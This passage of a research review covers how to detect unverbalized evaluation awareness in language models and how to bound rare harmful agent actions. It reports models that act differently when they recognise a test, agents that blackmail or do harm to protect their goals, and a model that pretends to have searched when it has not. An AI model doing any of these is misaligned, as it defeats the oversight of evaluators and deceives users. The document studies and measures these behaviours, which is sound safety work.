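These experiments assume that steering affects behaviour only through awareness, an exclusion restriction like the one for an instruction to write tests. Zhuang and Aranguri cite two reasons to doubt this. Aranguri and Bloom found that directions used to suppress awareness overlap with directions that represent what the user intends, so steering could also make a model worse at noticing harmful intent. The model would then comply more often whether or not it recognised a test. Read and colleagues found that unrelated directions could work as well as the dedicated awareness directions. Steering studies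 therefore need unrelated directions as placebos, for the same reason that insertion studies need neutral sentences.

The words and the hidden state may also both contribute to the behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. Steering it towards recognising a test made it act more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. But further experiments indicated that putting the recognition into words reinforced the behaviour. If both contribute, deleting the words would remove only part of the effect, as Hobbhahn reports for Apollo's experiments.

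### Behaviour that remains when the words are gone

The clearest evidence for a separate hidden state comes from models with a known, harmless response to tests. Researchers trained models to add type hints to Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. Type hints are optional labels that show what kind of data a piece of code expects. An unusual number of them therefore reveals that a model is treating a prompt as a test.

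Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled the reasoning of one such model until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often on test-like prompts than on matched prompts that resembled ordinary use. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining gap was 65 percentage points. Each model generated its own replacement text, so clumsy editing can't explain why the behaviour persisted.

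In an earlier experiment, a similar model often used type hints on test prompts even without explicitly mentioning the test. It used them on about 70% of test prompts and 12% of ordinary ones, and almost all of the excess was in responses that mentioned the test. When the researcher resampled those responses until they no longer mentioned it, about half still contained type hints.

In these models, then, the state that the sentence reported could affect the code even without the sentence. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to other models, since training created the link between tests and type hints. Any mentions the researchers missed would also make the hidden part look larger than it is.

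A hidden influence can also act through reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions and a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 responses in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each response into a prompt that had no hint, and had the model finish the response. The more of the original reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

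The hint influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If recognising a test works the same way, deleting the sentences that mention the test would leave the rest of the reasoning that the recognition had shaped.

This also makes the number of mentions a poor measure of awareness. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Asking the model can also mislead, because the question may prompt a recognition that played no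 part in the original behaviour.

Reading the activations isn't yet a dependable alternative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal direction that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six models they studied. But the signal's strength was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. Pushing three of the models towards the test end of the direction made them mention tests more often, so the internal state can influence what a model says, even though neither predicts the other well.

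Donnelly and colleagues built a stricter test of such detectors. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted this reliably, even though the model was responding to fairly obvious cues.

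Evaluators can randomise the likely causes of the hidden state instead of measuring it. They could give a model the same task with randomly assigned cues about whether it is being tested, then compare its behaviour across all runs, including those where it doesn't mention a test. They need to choose the cues carefully, because cues can affect behaviour in other ways. Abdelnabi and Salem, for example, replaced realistic web addresses with ones containing words such as "mock". A model may infer from such an address that it is being tested, but the address also makes harm to real people less likely.

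## Rare harmful actions and conditions never tested

Models blackmailed often enough that researchers could study what led them to do it, but many of the actions that worry evaluators most never occur in a test. Evaluators can then use the log only to put an upper limit on how often the agent would take such an action, and can't estimate what would happen if it did.

### The rule of three

If an agent takes a harmful action in a share p of runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

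(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to limit the plausible rate of side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

After 10,000 runs without a case, the upper limit on the rate is 0.03%, or 300,000 cases in a billion uses. The true rate may be zero, but lowering the limit to one case in a billion uses would take 3 billion runs without a case.

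*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. Similar questions can greatly change the limit for agents:

| The 10,000 runs without a case | Upper limit | Cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, with a judge that notices every case | 0.03% | 300,000 |
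| The judge notices only 60% of cases | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| The action was possible in only 1,000 of the runs | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100 runs on each of 100 tasks, and the task alone determines whether the action occurs | 3% | 30 million |

The third row applies to sandboxes, which are closed-off test computers. An agent without internet access can't leak data, so its runs are no evidence that it wouldn't leak data if it had access. In the last row, repeating a task adds no information, so the evaluator effectively has only 100 observations.

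The risk per run also depends on the run's length. If each test run had 50 steps, 10,000 runs without a harmful action bound the risk per step at 3/500,000. A deployed run of 5,000 steps could then carry a risk of up to 3%, even if the risk per step never rises.

A small test can easily miss harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

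Mistakes by the judge could explain part of that increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests. But the actual judge flagged responses by another model, Olmo 3 7B, to only 17.9% of requests, so its error rate is probably lower than one in 10,000.

### Moving from tests to deployment

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate under the test conditions, but that bound may not hold in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study the related problem of transportability, which concerns when researchers can apply an effect measured by experiment in one population to another where they can't experiment.

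Let x stand for the conditions of a run, such as the type of task, its length and the agent's permissions, and let Y be 1 if the agent takes the harmful action. The rate in deployment is

Σ P_deploy(x) × P(Y = 1 | x) = E_test[w(X) × Y], where w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_test(x).

The formula gives a test run more weight if its conditions are more common in deployment than in the tests. It requires harm to be equally likely in tests and deployment under the same conditions, which fails if a model behaves better when it detects a test. It also requires every condition in deployment to have some chance of appearing in the tests, because the weight divides by that chance.

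Here is an invented example with 10,000 test runs:

| Conditions | Test runs | Harmful runs | Share of deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, dummy credentials | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) | 50% | 0.56 |
| Long run, dummy credentials | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40% | 4 |
| Real credentials | 0 | Unknown | 10% | Undefined |

The overall rate in the tests is 0.29%. The first two rows contribute 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.85% to the deployment rate. The last row could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the deployment rate is between 0.85% and 10.85%, and another million runs with dummy credentials would not narrow that range. An analyst who dropped the last row and rescaled the others would report 0.94%, which assumes that real credentials make no difference.

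Where the tests do contain the relevant conditions, reweighting the runs can change how agents compare. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service benchmark in which some simulated users push the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company with unusually persistent customers should give more weight to the runs with these users.

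Real credentials are hard to include in a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast.

Tests of a single agent also contain none of the histories that arise when several agents work together, because each agent reads what the others write. Adding a second agent to the tests would help, but ten agents might still produce situations that two never do.

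A test labelled "long" might have 200 steps when a long deployed run has 5,000, so the tests may still not cover long runs. A short test can also end before the agent reaches the decision that matters. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could protect only by doing harm. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the relevant messages were open and the prompt said that this action was the only way. When the model had to work out for itself that the action was the only way, the rate was 25.4%. When it also had to find the messages in a mailbox, the rate was 2.8%.

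But 84% of the mailbox runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. When the agent did reach a decision, it chose the harmful action about 18% of the time. An agent that is better at searching a mailbox, or has more time to search, might therefore cause much more harm without being any more willing to do so.

An analyst can fill an empty row with a model's prediction but cannot check that prediction against the data. Frauen and colleagues explain that two different objectives can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. They suggest bounding the probability of harm across all the objectives consistent with a model's behaviour so far.

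### A forecast checked against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid reweighting by starting from real conversations. They take conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. The share of these responses with some kind of misconduct is their forecast for the new model.

The test of this simulation used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and covered 20 kinds of misconduct. When the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

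The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product, and little came from the change in conversations between the two models. Matching the users' messages was therefore not enough to match the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

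For coding agents inside the company, a language model imitated tool responses using the original records and a copy of the code. When another model tried to pick out the real run, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is promising for agents that can't safely use live systems, although the original records help less when the new model being tested takes a very different path from the recorded one.

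The method provides little evidence about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked.

### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to occur naturally. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied it to models with one to four layers, far smaller than a chatbot. The paper estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

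Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for this by weighting each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose the output is triggered by one in a million inputs from the original distribution and half of those from the new one, and that each triggering input is 500,000 times as likely under the new distribution. In 1,000 draws, about 500 inputs trigger the output, each with a weight of 1/500,000. The estimate is 500 / 500,000 / 1,000, or one in a million.

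Importance sampling did better than ordinary sampling in these tests, but it has to find some triggering inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more likely stages. For example, nine stages with a 10% chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. The method relies on a statistical description of the model's internal activations, so a poor description will bias the result.

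Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole responses from chat models. They steered a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled responses from it and reweighted them to match the original model. With this method, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

The unsafe version must be able to produce every response that the original can. Mixing the two models guarantees this in principle. But if the unsafe version hardly ever writes the kind of harmful responses that the original does, a few hundred samples will probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low with no obvious sign of the error.

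Each of these estimates also applies to only one prompt, and small changes in wording matter. The model Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A deployment forecast must therefore also account for how often users will choose each wording.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate such probabilities over a distribution of prompts. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals, and they tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generate the prompts with another language model, so the prompts may not resemble what users ask.

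For agents, the importance weights multiply at every turn, so 20 choices reduced 10,000 runs to an effective sample size below one. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that do not reason before answering.

Wu and Hilton suggest handling untested conditions by defining a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything a model could encounter in deployment. That would create overlap by design, but for an agent, someone would also have to build the websites, accounts and other agents that respond to its actions.

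### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values. The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

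Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the output and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

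When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise see 900 harmless responses and conclude that the risk is zero. But each forecast uses only ten data points, so a different set of test prompts could produce a noticeably different forecast.

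The method explicitly assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model or users give it new kinds of work. Ten prompts from runs with dummy credentials can't show how steeply the risk rises with real credentials.

### Forcing the harmful action to begin

An evaluator can also insert the beginning of a harmful action and let the agent continue. This fills the other gap in the log by showing what follows an action the agent never took on its own.

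In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager had their model choose between harm and refusal with a single token, then act on the choice with a tool call. They inserted each choice in turn across 252 conflicts. The model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and 3.4% of the time after an inserted refusal. If w is the model's own probability of making the harmful choice, the overall rate of harmful action is

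3.4% + 94.7% × w.

When w is 50%, the rate is about 51%. When w is 0.1%, the rate is 3.5%, and nearly all of it comes from runs in which the model chose to refuse but did harm anyway. The 98.1% figure is the same in both cases, so judging how dangerous the model is also requires an estimate of w.

Jaipersaud and Creager could read w from the token probabilities because the model made its choice at one known point. An agent might begin a harmful action at any step of a run, so the rate depends on how often each history arises, how likely the agent is to begin the action after that history, and how likely it is to finish. Forcing the agent to begin measures only how likely it is to finish, and only in histories that the evaluator picked. For example, an agent might abandon a deletion that it was forced to begin early in an uneventful run, but complete one that it began itself after hours of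 errors.

Forced starts are still a good way to test safeguards. Suppose the agent never began a deletion in 10,000 runs, and a monitor stopped 99% of forced ones. If the monitor worked equally well on deletions the agent began itself, the upper limit would fall from 300,000 completed deletions in a billion uses to about 3,000. But a forced deletion may be easier to spot than one the agent planned.

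### What an evaluation report should state

Evaluators can report overlap only if they record the conditions of every run. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the full instructions, tools and stopping rules; every model response, tool call and error; and the final submission with the grader's input, rubric and decision. When looking for a rare harmful act, they advise focusing mainly on not missing cases, since people can easily check the few that a judge flags.

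*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of such a record. The agents attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges on an isolated Linux machine with a command line and Python. The prompt told them that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not that they were being evaluated. From this description, a reader can see that the runs provide little evidence about how an agent would behave with a company's real passwords.

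A report that draws conclusions about deployment should also state:

- which harmful actions never occurred, and in how many runs the agent had the tools and permissions to take them
- the number of separate tasks, the share of planted cases that the judge found, and the upper limit for each set of conditions
- the conditions expected in deployment, their share of use, and which of them the tests lacked
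- the largest weights and the effective sample size, if the evaluator reweighted the runs
- the distribution of prompts behind any estimate of a rare behaviour
- the results of forced starts, separately from any estimate of how often the agent would begin the action itself.

Suppose an evaluator ran an agent 10,000 times on 2,000 tasks, always alone and with dummy credentials. A judge that had caught 90 of 100 planted data deletions found none by the agent in these runs. If the task largely determines whether the agent deletes data, the 95% upper limit on the deletion rate under these conditions is 3 / (0.9 × 2,000), or about 0.17%. If 10% of real use will involve real credentials, the upper limit for all use is about 10%, almost all of it from the untested use with real credentials, where the deletion rate could be as high as 100%.
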